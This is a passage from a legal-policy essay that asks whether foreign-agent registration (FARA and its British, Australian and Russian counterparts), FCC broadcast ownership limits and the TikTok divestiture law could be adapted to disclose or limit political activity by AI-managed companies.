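The work must be for the principal or in its interests, and must be of at least one of these kinds:

1. political activities
2. public relations, publicity, political consulting, or supplying information about a foreign country
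3. collecting or handing out money or other things of value
4. representing the principal before a federal agency or official

"Political activities" are those that a person believes or intends will influence federal officials or any part of the American public on the policies of the United States or the interests of a foreign government or political party. An advertisement that attacks a state senator for closing a hospital might fall outside this definition, since it concerns state policy. But someone who placed it for a foreign company could still be a "publicity agent", because that term covers anyone who publishes information of any kind, including by advertising.

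FARA exempts diplomats from registering, along with people who engage only in private, nonpolitical trade, in genuine religious, academic, scientific or artistic work, or in collecting money for medical aid, food and clothing. Lawyers may represent a foreign client in court without registering. A lobbyist for a foreign company can instead register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which requires less information, but a lobbyist for a foreign government cannot. Another exemption, which is loosely worded, covers activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". An AI version of the law would need at least the trade exemption, or the staff of an AI-managed shop might have to register for handling its money.

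### What registrants file

An agent must register under oath with the Justice Department within ten days of becoming one. A consultant who places political advertisements for a foreign company, for example, would have to file her contract, including any terms agreed orally, and say who owns and controls her client. She would also have to report what the client paid her in the previous 60 days, how she spent it, and any political donations of her own.

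After that, she would file an update every six months. She would send the department two copies of each advertisement within 48 hours of starting to distribute it, and label each one with a conspicuous statement that she was distributing it for the foreign company. If she wrote to a member of Congress on the company's behalf, she would have to disclose her registration. She would keep her records for three years after the work ended, and officials could inspect them. The public could read her registration online.

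Wilful violations carry up to five years in prison. The Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000, but the general federal law on fines raises it to $250,000, according to the law firm Saul Ewing's annual review, *The Foreign Agents Registration Act* (2026). Failing to label material carries a lighter penalty. The Attorney General can also ask a court to order someone to register or to stop acting as an agent.

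Barry (2026), in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, writes that the law requires disclosure without banning any particular activity. It does forbid agents to accept fees that depend on political success, but this limits their pay rather than their speech. Still, Congress did not regard disclosure as neutral, and a House committee hoped in a 1937 report that a "spotlight of pitiless publicity" would deter propaganda.

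Publicity deters people who have reputations to protect. An AI may not care about its reputation, but its human go-between probably would care about theirs. In the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016), prosecutors and FBI agents who had worked on FARA cases said that it was often the American agent who wanted to avoid registering, in order to look independent. A human lobbyist hired by an AI might have the same reason to hide the client.

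### How AI reverses the roles of agent and principal

Software companies call a program that carries out tasks for someone an "AI agent." Under FARA, the agent is the person in the United States and the principal is the foreign party giving the orders. An AI manager reverses this arrangement, because the AI is the agent and the principal is often an American citizen.

FARA registers people who act for foreign principals, so a law that kept its structure would have to apply to a person or firm that acts at an AI's direction. A legislature could instead register the AI agents themselves. That register might be useful for other reasons, but it would list tools that work for people.

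Suppose a company's AI manager emails a freelance media buyer and tells her to run advertisements against a senator. Her instructions come from the AI, but her legal client is the company. A statute would therefore do better to name the AI-directed entity, rather than the AI, as the principal. This would also avoid the question of whether software can be a "person", which FARA defines to include individuals, companies, organisations and other combinations of individuals.

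FARA's disclosure rules are meant to identify the foreigner who may be directing an intermediary. If an AI follows its American owner's standing instruction on business taxes, it is passing on a citizen's wishes, and similar rules would identify that citizen. Voters would probably learn more from the owner's name than from a disclosure that software had picked the senator.

The word "request" would cause more trouble, because a law that copied FARA literally could make ordinary users of an AI into the AI's agents. If a chatbot suggests that an officer write to a senator, and the officer does so, someone could argue that the officer acted at the AI's request.

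The Justice Department has already interpreted the agency relationship broadly when the principal is foreign. In a March 2024 advisory opinion summarised in ICNL's *Foreign Agents Registration Act*, it told an American organisation to register because of its "coordination" with a foreign government office and political party, although the organisation had denied acting at their order or request.

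#### When the registrant is an AI-managed company

FARA may already apply to some AI-managed companies. If the Toronto dentist owns a Delaware AIC and tells its AI manager to campaign against American tariffs, the company would be acting for a foreign principal and would probably have to register, whether a person or an AI managed it.

It is less clear who would sign the form. A company's registration must be sworn by a majority of its officers or directors, or of the people who perform their functions, but the AIC's manager is software. Delaware's draft would treat an AI agent as a "person" for some purposes of state law, but a state can't change how a federal law defines the word.

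FARA also makes each officer and director personally responsible for the company's registration, even after the company dissolves. An AIC might have no human in either role. The Justice Department could argue that the dentist performs a director's functions because the dentist, as owner, can replace the manager or close the company. The Attorney General could also try to settle the question by regulation, although the threat of prison would still not deter software.

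### Evidence that AI can lobby

John Nay, one of the people behind the Delaware proposal, published an early experiment on AI lobbying, *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, in 2023. He gave an OpenAI language model information about public companies and bills in Congress, and asked whether each bill was relevant to a given company. When the output was yes, the model wrote a letter asking the sponsor to change the bill.

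Nay checked the model's judgments of relevance against hundreds of known answers. The model did better than always answering "not relevant" would have, while the previous OpenAI model did worse. This was a modest result, and Nay did not measure whether the letters would persuade anyone. Those models are also long out of date. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are better evidence of how well AI can persuade people, although they tested members of the public, not legislators.

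In Nay's experiment, the AI played a lobbyist whose client was a company, so the AI was the agent. Nay also worried that AI might influence the law in ways that do not reflect human intentions. That concern is closer to the case in which an AI is the principal, but his experiment did not test it.

Mass campaigns of public comments predate current language models. In 2017, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, and New York's Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake. One college student had used simple automated software to submit millions of them under invented names. Current language models could make such a campaign harder to spot by wording every comment differently.

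People chose the cause in both examples. There seems to be no documented case of an AI deciding for itself which law to lobby for and then hiring people to help, so a registration law for that situation would be a precaution.

### What each test case would disclose

If the law excluded suggestions, the assisted company would have nothing to register, because its own officers chose to oppose the senator. A general law on labelling AI-written advertisements might apply, but voters would learn from the label how the company produced the advertisement, not who decided to run it.

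Under a law modeled on FARA, the AI-managed company's freelance media buyer would register and label the advertisements. But the AI could instead buy them through an automated exchange, and a law that applied only to agents would then require nobody to register. FARA puts the duty on the agent partly because the principal is usually abroad. American courts can reach an AI-managed company in Ohio, so a legislature could require the company itself to report. That requirement would be closer to ordinary campaign finance disclosure than to FARA.

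If the AI wrote 100,000 versions of an advertisement, the rule on filing copies would require two of each, or 200,000 documents. Software could file them easily, but no official could read them all. FARA also limits this filing duty largely to material meant for two or more people, so a private conversation between an AI and one voter might not need to be filed. The labelling duty has no such limit, and since AI can persuade people in conversation, a label at the start of each chat could be more useful than an archive of advertisements.

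FARA's structure best suits an AI-directed entity with no owner, because a consultant who works for it is acting for an AI rather than for a human client behind the software. Under FARA, prosecutors don't have to prove the exact identity of a foreign principal outside the United States. A similar rule for AI would be especially useful because it could cover a consultant who takes instructions and money from an anonymous account run by software, even if investigators never identify the model.

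The consultant would still need to know, or have reason to suspect, that she was working for an AI. Otherwise the law would punish people for failing to detect what their clients had hidden from them.

### Decades of weak enforcement

The 2016 audit found that the Justice Department had brought only seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas to FARA charges, and two in guilty pleas to other charges. The remaining two failed, one because the time limit for prosecution had passed and the other after the lead prosecutor resigned. The department had not asked a court for a civil injunction since 1991.

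Many registrants also filed late. In a sample of 78, the Office of the Inspector General found that 62 per cent of first registrations were late and that half of the registrants had missed the deadline for at least one update. The auditors chose the sample partly for risk, so late filing may have been less common among registrants as a whole. The number of active registrants fell from 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014. Officials suspected that new fees and the exemption for registered lobbyists had caused the decline, but the auditors could not confirm this.

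Eight people ran the registration unit at the time. They looked for unregistered agents in publications, on websites and in lobbying reports, and sent about 130 letters of inquiry over ten years, but they could not compel anyone to hand over information. They concluded that 38 of the recipients had to register.

FBI agents complained that officials at Justice Department headquarters were slow and reluctant to approve charges, and the officials replied that FARA's main purpose was disclosure. Prosecutors similarly said in Legal News' *Justice Dept. criticized over foreign lobbying enforcement* that people could give "undue weight" to criminal cases when judging enforcement. That is reasonable, since a disclosure law can work well without sending anyone to prison. But Barry cites a 1990 finding by congressional auditors that only about half of the foreign lobbyists who should have registered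 had done so.

These methods would find few AI-directed entities. The unit's staff could notice a former senator who suddenly began praising a foreign government, but an AI-managed company that buys advertisements in its own name looks like any other company.

### The revival after 2016

Enforcement increased after Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election. Barry reports that prosecutors then charged seven people under FARA, as many as in the previous half-century. The number of active registrants rose 72 per cent, from 346 in 2015 to 595 in 2025. Barry attributes the rise to the threat of prosecution, which is plausible, although foreign governments may also have hired more lobbyists.

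Prosecutors did not always persuade juries. In 2019, a jury acquitted Gregory Craig, a former White House counsel, of lying to investigators about his work for Ukraine. In 2022, another jury acquitted Tom Barrack, a friend and fundraiser of Donald Trump, of secretly acting for the United Arab Emirates. Linda Sun, a former aide to two governors of New York, went on trial in 2025 on charges that included acting for China in violation of FARA. The jury could not agree on any count, and jury selection for a second trial is due in January 2027.

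Some of the best-known "foreign agent" cases relied on laws other than FARA, so counting them as FARA cases overstates its record in court. Prosecutors charged Barrack under section 951 of the federal criminal code, which requires people acting for a foreign government to notify the Attorney General. Justice Department officials described that law to the auditors as "espionage lite". The 2024 conviction of Senator Robert Menendez involved another law, which forbids public officials to act as foreign agents.

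In a criminal case under FARA, prosecutors must prove that the accused knew the law prohibited what they were doing. This would be difficult if nobody at an AI-managed company had thought about registration, but easier if the accused were a consultant who had ignored a letter from the Justice Department.

#### The suit against Steve Wynn

In May 2022, the Justice Department sued the casino developer Steve Wynn to make him register for work he had allegedly done for China, after officials had advised him to register and he had refused. It was the department's first such civil suit in more than 30 years.

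The law firm Wiley Rein explains why the suit to make Wynn register failed in *Closing the FARA Retroactive Registration Loophole* (2025). Judge James Boasberg dismissed the suit in October 2022 because an earlier appeals decision had held that the offence of failing to register ends when the agent stops working for the principal. In 2024, an appeals court agreed that Wynn no longer had to register, and that December it refused to rehear the case.

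This result is hard to reconcile with the Act's provision that the end of the relationship "shall not relieve such agent from his obligation to file". Courts elsewhere in the country don't have to follow the decision. Where it applies, the government can still prosecute a wilful failure to register for five years after the agent's last act, but it can't use a civil suit to make a former agent disclose the work.

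The same rule would badly weaken a civil registration law for AI. An AI could hire a media buyer on Monday, run $200,000 of advertisements that week and end the contract on Friday, before FARA's ten-day registration deadline. By the time officials learned of the campaign, nobody would still have a duty to register. A legislature that copied FARA would need to state much more clearly that the duty continues after the relationship ends.

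In 2025, Senators Chuck Grassley and Gary Peters proposed the Foreign Agents Transparency Act, which would amend FARA to let the Justice Department require foreign agents to register after their work had ended, including for work done in the five years before the bill became law. House members introduced a companion bill, and the law firm Saul Ewing lists both bills as referred to committee.

### Enforcement since February 2025

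On 5 February 2025, Pam Bondi, then Attorney General, told prosecutors to bring criminal charges under FARA and section 951 only for conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She directed the registration unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulation and public guidance, and disbanded an FBI task force on foreign influence.

Prosecutors soon cited the memo in a pending case, asking a judge to dismiss foreign-agent charges against Representative Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat accused of taking bribes from interests in Azerbaijan and Mexico. The judge agreed in August 2025, and President Trump pardoned Cuellar on the remaining charges that December. According to Saul Ewing, the department began no significant new FARA prosecutions in 2025.

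It produced little lasting guidance either. In October and November, the department published 17 advisory opinions on who had to register and then took them down. A proposed regulation from January 2025, which would have narrowed the commercial exemptions, had not advanced by the firm's May 2026 review.

Congress and the states were more active. In December 2025, the Senate passed two bills on lobbying disclosure. One would make lobbyists identify foreign governments that help direct their work, even if those governments pay nothing. The other would make lobbyists disclose whether they rely on FARA's lobbying exemption. Robert Kelner and colleagues at the law firm Covington noted that the Senate had passed nearly identical bills in the two previous Congresses, and were unsure whether the House would act. None of the 2025 bills that Saul Ewing describes deals with AI.

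The firm also counts six states that adopted laws resembling FARA in 2025. Arkansas, Louisiana, Nebraska, Oklahoma and Texas require some people who work for designated hostile countries or groups to register, while Florida restricts charitable donations from such countries. The penalties range from a fine of up to $500 for an ordinary violation in Arkansas to five years in prison for a wilful one in Oklahoma. A state could therefore adopt a disclosure law for AI-directed entities without waiting for Congress, and a rule about a state senator's election might fit more naturally in state law.

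### Vagueness and selective use

Critics say FARA is so broad that officials can choose whom to pursue. Barry gives the example of someone who shares their views on American trade policy at a French friend's request. Read literally, the Act's definition of a political consultant might require that person to register. The Act sets no minimum amount of activity for registration, and it doesn't define acting "in the interests of" a foreign principal.

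The Justice Department has required registration in some surprising cases. In 1984, it decided that an organisation promoting tourism to a foreign country had to register because tourism brings that country money and jobs. In *The War on 'Foreign Influence'*, Petti (2024) reports that the department also made an anti-abortion group register for hosting a foreign delegation at a march in Washington. An environmental group had to register because it received money from a Norwegian development fund.

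Petti also recalls the Cold War prosecution of W.E.B. Du Bois, the Black writer and civil rights leader, whom the government tried to portray as a Soviet agent because of his campaign for peace. Although the court acquitted him, his case shows that the government can use a disclosure law against people with unpopular opinions.

More recent requests for investigations have also followed political lines. In September 2025, President Trump directed federal terrorism investigators to investigate organisations with foreign ties that might be breaking FARA by supporting domestic terrorism. In December, 26 Republican state attorneys general asked the Justice Department to investigate two climate groups. Either request might lead investigators to a real violation, but an investigation can be expensive and damaging even if it finds nothing.

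#### Senator Cruz and the Centre for the Governance of AI

In November 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland alleging that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, had tried to shape American AI policy without registering under FARA. He was concerned that European ideas about regulation could hold back American AI companies. Wiley Rein summarises the letter in *Senator Urges DOJ to Investigate Foreign Influence Over U.S. AI Policy* (2024).

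His evidence was that the Centre had co-hosted a San Francisco conference on testing AI models, answered federal agencies' requests for public comments, testified at a Senate forum on AI and lobbied policymakers. The government invites people to do several of these things, but FARA has no general exemption for responding to such an invitation. The allegation was therefore not absurd, but it shows how easily the law can apply to ordinary policy research.

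Cruz anticipated the reply that the Centre had an American branch. He argued that the branch was a shell with a virtual office and that foreign citizens ran the organisation. If an AI-managed company had an American owner who signed whatever the software recommended, a regulator would similarly have to argue that the owner didn't make the company's decisions.

A law like FARA for AI-directed entities would also give officials a new way to investigate groups that work on AI policy. These groups are likely to use AI heavily, and an official who disliked their conclusions could demand records to find out whether AI had directed the work.

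#### Russia's law on foreign agents

Russia has taken foreign-agent registration much further than the United States. Its 2012 law, which Russian officials defended by pointing to FARA, required organisations that received foreign money and engaged in loosely defined political activity to register as "foreign agents". The government later extended the law to news outlets and individuals, and since December 2022 it has been able to list someone for being under "foreign influence" without showing that they received any foreign money. People on the list must label what they publish, and may not teach children or organise public events.

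Under FARA, agents register themselves, and the Justice Department has to go to court to force them to register, whereas the Russian government decides who goes on its list of foreign agents. FARA also requires a label only on material distributed for a particular client, not on everything a person writes.

An AI law could easily lose those protections. If it allowed an official to list any company "under AI influence", almost every business would qualify, and the official could choose to list only those whose politics were inconvenient. A narrow definition and a court hearing before any listing would reduce this danger, though Cruz's letter suggests that the threat of an investigation would remain.

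### Whether disclosure is a small enough burden

The Supreme Court's decision in *Meese v. Keene* (1987) supports the argument that a label leaves the message available. The Court upheld FARA's use of the term "political propaganda" for some foreign material. A California state senator wanted to show three Canadian films about nuclear war and acid rain, but feared that the term would damage his reputation. The Court replied that he could still show them, and that disclosure gave the audience more information. In 1995, Congress replaced the term with "informational materials" in most of the Act.

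The decision would help a state that wanted to require the label "An AI chose to run this advertisement". The label would be true and, unlike "propaganda", not obviously insulting.

FARA requires registration as well as labeling. Barry considers the registration requirements onerous and argues that the law's breadth threatens civil society groups. A small charity might give up foreign funding rather than pay a lawyer to decide whether it had to register. Under a similar law for AI-directed entities, a human consultant might refuse work from an AI-managed company, and the disclosure requirement would then act as a partial ban.

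The burden on an AI-managed company itself could be much lighter. Delaware's draft already requires an AIC's manager to document every action, so reporting its political spending would take almost no extra work. The main drawback might be the owner's loss of privacy, particularly if the report included the instructions given to the AI.

Barry wants Congress to narrow FARA's main definitions and write a separate law for foreign digital misinformation. He argues that FARA deals poorly with online campaigns because it applies only to conduct in the United States and because agency is hard to prove. AI-directed entities raise both problems, since their software can run on a server anywhere and may need no human agent. Barry's approach suggests covering them with a short, separate disclosure law instead of amending FARA.

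### The British and Australian registers

Britain's Foreign Influence Registration Scheme, which began on 1 July 2025, covers fewer kinds of foreign principal than FARA. Its basic tier applies to people whom a foreign power directs to influence British politics. A foreign power means a government, a similar state body or a governing party, so private companies and private individuals do not count.

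The enhanced tier applies to powers that ministers have listed, beginning with Russia and Iran. People must register almost anything they do in Britain at the direction of a listed power, whether or not it is political. The maximum prison sentence is five years, compared with two in the basic tier.

Official guidance on the British scheme also addresses "request", the word that causes so much trouble in FARA. It treats a request as a direction only if the foreign power has leverage over the person, such as a contract, a payment or the ability to punish a refusal. Applied to AI, this test would exclude an officer who follows a chatbot's suggestion, because the chatbot can't dismiss the officer or withhold pay. It would include the freelance media buyer, whom an AI manager can hire, pay and drop. Of the wording that could be borrowed, this would best distinguish AI-assisted companies from AI-managed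 ones.

A two-tier system might also suit AI. A legislature could require AI-managed companies to report only their political spending, and require people who work for ownerless entities to register all their work for those entities. Ministers can list Russia by name, but an ownerless entity could evade such a listing by quickly changing its name or forming another company. The stricter tier would therefore have to apply to a kind of entity rather than to named ones, and officials would have to prove that an entity was of that kind.

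Australia's Foreign Influence Transparency Scheme, created in 2018, applies the same basic rules to all countries. A parliamentary review reported in 2024 that the scheme had serious flaws and needed substantial reform. A register that treated all AI-directed entities alike could fail in a similar way if it filled up with harmless companies that reported honestly, while the few that wanted to hide their AI managers stayed off it.

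## Limits on foreign ownership of broadcasters and media platforms

FARA depends on people to register themselves, and many don't. Broadcast law has less of this problem because nobody may run a television or radio station without a licence from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), and foreign investors must get permission before taking a large stake. Requiring permission in advance might also work for stations run by AI, but the existing limits are based on shares and votes, which an AI doesn't have.

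### What section 310 requires

The limits are in section 310 of title 47 of the U.S. Code, part of the Communications Act of 1934. As the FCC summarises them, they work at several levels:

- A foreign government or its representative may not hold any radio licence.
- A foreign citizen, or a company organised under foreign law, may not hold a broadcast licence.
- Foreigners together may not own more than 20 per cent of a company that holds a broadcast licence.
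- Foreigners together may own more than 25 per cent of an American parent company that controls a licence holder only if the FCC allows it.

Large broadcasters usually keep their licences in subsidiaries, so the 25 per cent limit on parent companies matters most in practice. The FCC has no power to waive the 20 per cent limit for broadcasters.

The FCC applies the 25 per cent limit more strictly than the statute's wording suggests. *Commission Policies and Procedures Under Section 310(b)(4) of the Communications Act* (2013) requires a company to get the FCC's express consent before its foreign ownership passes 25 per cent. The statute lets the FCC refuse or revoke a licence if it finds that doing so would serve the public interest, which suggests that foreign ownership above the limit is acceptable unless the FCC objects.

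Section 310 also requires FCC approval before control of a station passes to anyone new, American or foreign. Before deciding whether to approve a transfer, the FCC traces the voting rights back to individual people. In 2025, when Skydance took over Paramount, the owner of CBS, the FCC recorded that David Ellison held 64.5 per cent of the votes in his family's companies. It traced the other 35.5 per cent through another company and a revocable trust to his father, Larry Ellison.

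Until 1996, the Act also limited the number of foreign officers and directors at a parent company. Congress repealed those limits that year but kept the ones on ownership. The repealed rule would be a closer model for AI because it concerned who ran the company, not only who owned it.

### Counting a holding through a chain of companies

Suppose a Canadian pension fund holds 60 per cent of the equity and votes in an American holding company. The holding company holds 40 per cent of the equity and votes in a broadcaster's parent company. An American family owns the other 60 per cent of the parent and controls it.

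The FCC calculates the fund's share of the equity by multiplying the stakes at each level of ownership. Here, 60 per cent of 40 per cent is 24 per cent, just under the limit.

For votes, however, a link of 50 per cent or more counts as 100 per cent, because whoever has a majority in the holding company can decide how it votes all its shares in the parent. The fund therefore has 40 per cent of the parent's votes (100 per cent of 40 per cent), and the parent needs FCC approval.

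A company can easily calculate its foreign ownership if it knows who its shareholders are, but a listed company often doesn't, because banks and brokers hold most shares on behalf of clients. The FCC (2016) adopted rules that let a listed company rely on what it knows, or reasonably should know, from the ordinary course of business, so it no longer has to survey its shareholders.

### Wartime propaganda and scarce frequencies

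Congress adopted an early version of the limits in 1912. According to the FCC's 2013 ruling, they were meant to protect ship-to-shore and government messages in wartime and to keep foreign propaganda off the air. Arun (2026), in *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure*, puts more weight on the technology, writing that the main concern was that frequencies were limited and foreign owners might find ways to interfere with American military signals.

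How far the case for these limits extends to AI depends on their purpose. If it was to stop hostile outsiders from choosing what Americans hear, a similar argument could apply to an AI that chooses a station's programmes, and perhaps to one that runs a website. If it was to protect a limited number of frequencies, the argument applies only to media that use those frequencies.

The FCC has treated broadcasters more strictly than telephone companies because broadcasters "exercise editorial discretion over the content of their transmissions", while telephone companies only carry other people's messages. In 2013, the National Association of Broadcasters argued that this concern was outdated because the main danger from abroad was now cyberattacks on communications networks. The FCC disagreed, pointing out that local stations still carry news, storm warnings and alerts about missing children.

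The FCC's *Protecting Our Communications Networks by Promoting Transparency Regarding Foreign Adversary Control* (2026) adds that a hostile government could use a station to send false emergency alerts or suppress real ones. An unsupervised AI might do either by mistake. That would be a good reason to have a person check emergency alerts, but not to keep AI away from editorials about state senators.

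### How the FCC has applied the limit

#### Fox and News Corporation

Rupert Murdoch, who was born in Australia, became an American citizen in 1985 so that he could buy the six stations that formed the core of the Fox network. He told the FCC that he controlled 76 per cent of the stock. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, later complained that this stock made up less than 1 per cent of the equity and that Murdoch's Australian company, News Corporation, held the rest, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FCC to Let Murdoch Keep Fox TV Stations*.

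After an 18-month investigation, the FCC commissioners ruled unanimously in May 1995 that Fox had broken the 25 per cent limit. The Independent reported that they also found Fox had not deceived them, because the FCC knew about the arrangement when it approved the purchase. They gave Murdoch a chance to show that the company's ownership served the public interest instead of ordering him to restructure it (Los Angeles Times, *FCC Offers Murdoch a Way Out on Broadcast Ownership Rule*, 1995). In July, they let him keep the stations.

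The ruling shows that a broadcaster can breach the limit through foreign money even if an American citizen holds most of the votes. An AI-managed station with American shareholders presents a different problem, because both the money and the votes are American and only the decisions come from software.

#### The move to case-by-case approval

Despite the Fox decision, lawyers long assumed that the FCC would not let foreigners own more than 25 per cent of a broadcaster's parent, according to a law firm's note on JD Supra. A coalition of broadcasters complained in 2012 that for over 80 years the agency had failed to use its power to approve larger stakes. By contrast, the National Association of Broadcasters counted about 150 approvals for telecommunications carriers.

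The FCC replied in 2013 that it would consider each request on its facts. Its chairman, Tom Wheeler, said this did not mean it would "rubber stamp" them. In 2016, the FCC gave broadcasters a standard procedure that lets a station's parent company ask for permission to be up to 100 per cent foreign-owned, even by investors it has not yet found. The parent company needs specific approval only for foreign investors that hold more than a set share, generally 5 per cent but 10 per cent in some circumstances.

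#### Gulf money in Paramount

In September 2026, the FCC approved foreign owners for a merged Paramount-Warner Bros. Paramount wanted to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN and HBO, with $24 billion from three state investment funds. Saudi Arabia's fund would contribute $10 billion, and Qatar's and Abu Dhabi's would contribute $7 billion each, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FCC approves foreign owners for a merged Paramount-Warner Bros* (2026).

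Foreign investors would own 49.5 per cent of the merged company's equity, including 38.5 per cent for the three funds (TV Technology, *FCC's Media Bureau Grants Paramount Foreign Ownership Waiver*). Paramount asked for permission to have foreign ownership of up to 100 per cent, to leave room for later investments, and the FCC's staff agreed (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *FCC grants Paramount's indirect ownership request for Gulf funds in Warner Bros*).

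FCC staff approved the foreign investment in the Paramount-Warner merger mainly because the investors would have no votes and the Ellison family would stay in control. They also accepted Paramount's assurance that nobody would interfere with editorial decisions at CBS News. Paramount must return to the FCC before it gives the investors votes or any other new rights. The investors may not "provide any commentary or guidance on Paramount's content decisions", according to The Straits Times' *US communications regulator approves foreign investment in Paramount-Warner merger*.

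Anna Gomez, a Democratic commissioner, objected that an investment of this size buys influence over what a media company says and makes. She also objected that the staff had decided without a vote of the full commission. A similar concern about influence underlies the state election laws that count small foreign shareholdings. The staff's answer resembles the federal election rule on who takes part in decisions.

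Gomez has a point about money, because an executive who needs another $10 billion next year may avoid annoying an investor, even one who has never commented on the news. The FCC can check whether the funds have votes much more easily than it can detect such caution.

The condition on commentary and guidance is a more useful model for AI than the 25 per cent limit, because it concerns who influences programmes and could sensibly apply even to someone who owned no shares. But if it were copied exactly, it would stop a newsroom from asking a chatbot for story ideas.

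#### Refusals

There seems to be no published figure for the share of foreign-ownership requests that the FCC has refused. Even a very low refusal rate might not mean the agency was lenient. Before 2013, many broadcasters presumably didn't apply because they expected the FCC to refuse, and investors can change a deal during the review to satisfy officials.

The FCC's clearest refusals concern Chinese telecommunications carriers and fall under another part of the Act. It denied an application from China Mobile's American subsidiary in 2019, and in 2021 and 2022 it revoked the authority of four more companies that the Chinese government ultimately controlled. The FCC decided in these cases that no conditions would remove the danger, whereas conditions were enough for Paramount.

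### Disclosure of foreign-adversary control

Ownership limits can miss a foreign government that controls a company by other means. In May 2025, the FCC proposed asking nearly all holders of its licences or permits about such control, and it adopted a modified version of the proposal in January 2026. Many licence holders must now attest whether a foreign adversary, a category that includes China, owns, controls or directs them, and give details if one does. The FCC can use a faster procedure to revoke the licences of those who don't comply.

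The definition of control covers anyone who acts "at the order, request, or under the direction or control" of a foreign adversary, which is almost the same wording as in FARA. It also covers people and companies that act for someone whom a foreign adversary supervises or mostly finances. According to an FCC compliance guide, a station with five or fewer employees has to file only if it is under such control.

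The FCC could use a similar form to ask every station whether a person or an AI chooses its news and editorials. This would cost little, and an owner who answered falsely could lose a valuable licence. The FCC would still need evidence to prove that an answer was false, but it already has a list of every station, so it would not have to search for them as FARA's officials must search for unregistered lobbyists.

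### The TikTok law

In 2024, Congress applied an ownership test to apps, which need no broadcast licence. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act barred app stores and hosting companies from supporting TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The president can designate other apps for the same treatment if a foreign adversary controls them and they pose a serious threat to national security.

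Under the Act, a company is under foreign-adversary control if it meets any of three tests:

1. It has its home or headquarters in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or is organised under the law of one of them.
2. People or companies from those countries own at least 20 per cent of it, directly or indirectly.
3. It is subject to the direction or control of such a person or company.

The last test doesn't depend on share ownership, so it could reach a company that is owned entirely by Americans but takes orders from the Chinese government. A version for AI could likewise cover companies that an AI system directs, although it would have to distinguish direction from advice.

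#### Why the Supreme Court upheld it

The government's two main reasons for the law were that China could use TikTok to collect data about Americans and that it could secretly change which videos they saw. The second is closer to the old fear of radio propaganda.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law on data-protection grounds. It decided that Congress would have passed the law to protect data even without concerns about manipulated videos. It also treated the provisions on TikTok as neutral about what anyone said on the app. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny and requires an important government interest and a law that does not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The justices stressed that their analysis was narrow.

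The Court's reasoning in the TikTok case offers limited help to someone defending a restriction on AI-directed entities. An American platform with an AI manager may collect as much data as TikTok, but it doesn't hand the data to a foreign adversary merely because software runs it. The government would need another reason, and would probably argue that AI should not decide what Americans see. The Court avoided ruling on the equivalent argument about foreign control in TikTok's case.

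A law that required human control of a platform, whatever the platform published, could be defended as content-neutral. A court might then apply intermediate scrutiny, which is easier to satisfy than strict scrutiny. But if the court decided that the law was really aimed at the AI's choice of messages, it would probably apply strict scrutiny.

#### Users' access to foreign platforms

Arun argues that the Court underestimated how much speech the law affected. The parties and the justices talked about TikTok's 170 million American users, but she points out that its videos also circulate on other platforms. American competitors have copied its format and its methods of choosing videos, so the app changes how even people who have never opened it communicate.

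She compares the case with *Lamont*, in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign publications by mail. Watching a video on TikTok also affects what the software shows others, so she thinks users are participants as well as listeners. She thinks Americans should have a right of access to foreign communication systems, not just to foreign ideas, and that the government should regulate particular harms before it forces a sale. She extends this argument to chatbots.

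Part of Arun's argument also supports the other side. She says a change of owner matters because owners shape what a platform promotes, as with X under Elon Musk. If so, Congress had reason to care whether a company subject to the Chinese government owned TikTok. The real disagreement is over narrower rules, such as rules on data. Arun thinks they could have dealt with the danger, while the Court didn't require Congress to try them first.

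Her argument would be stronger against a ban on AI-managed platforms. An ordinary AI manager isn't backed by a hostile state, and software might organise conversation in ways that no human owner would think of. Some might be harmful, but a legislature could address those directly.

#### How the divestiture ended

TikTok avoided permanent closure. President Trump issued an order on a sale in September 2025, and in December TikTok signed a deal to transfer its American operations to a group of investors led by the software company Oracle. ByteDance agreed to license its video recommendation algorithm to the new owners, as Arun describes, though many lawyers had expected them to take it over.

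Even supporters of the law criticised the licence. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who had defended the law from the beginning, wrote that he seriously doubted the deal addressed the security risks, partly because outsiders can't see how such a licence works. Arun sees a possible advantage in the licence because it may preserve what made TikTok different.

Both reactions suggest that the software matters at least as much as the shareholders. A forced sale would be an even weaker remedy for an AI-managed company, because the owner could sell every share to another American and the same AI could go on making the same decisions.

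### A station run by AI for American shareholders

Suppose five U.S. citizens own equal shares of a company that holds the licence for an Ohio television station. They let an AI manager choose the news, write the editorials and decide which political advertisements to accept. The station then broadcasts an editorial urging viewers to vote against a state senator.

Section 310's ownership limits don't apply to this station because it has no foreign owners, and that would still be true if the citizens held their shares through a chain of ten American companies. The rule on transfers of control might be more promising, because the FCC considers who controls a station in fact as well as who holds its shares. It traditionally looks at who decides on programmes, staff and finances, and at this station the AI may decide all three.

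But the owners could reply that they have transferred nothing. A station may delegate its daily work to a manager as long as the licence holder keeps ultimate control, and the owners can dismiss the AI at any time. Treating software as the new licence holder would also be odd, since it can't apply for a licence. The FCC would probably need a new rule, ideally with clear authority from Congress.

#### A condition requiring human control

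The new rule could be a licence condition requiring a person to control a station's programming. It would cover the Ohio station because it would apply to how a station makes decisions, whoever owns it.

A strict condition on "programming" would make music stations hire people to schedule songs, which software has done for years. A narrower condition could require a named person to choose the station's editorials and set its policy on political advertisements. The assisted company could easily meet this condition, since its officers already make political decisions. The owners of the Ohio station would have to take back a few decisions from the AI, but could leave it in charge of the weather graphics and late-night films.

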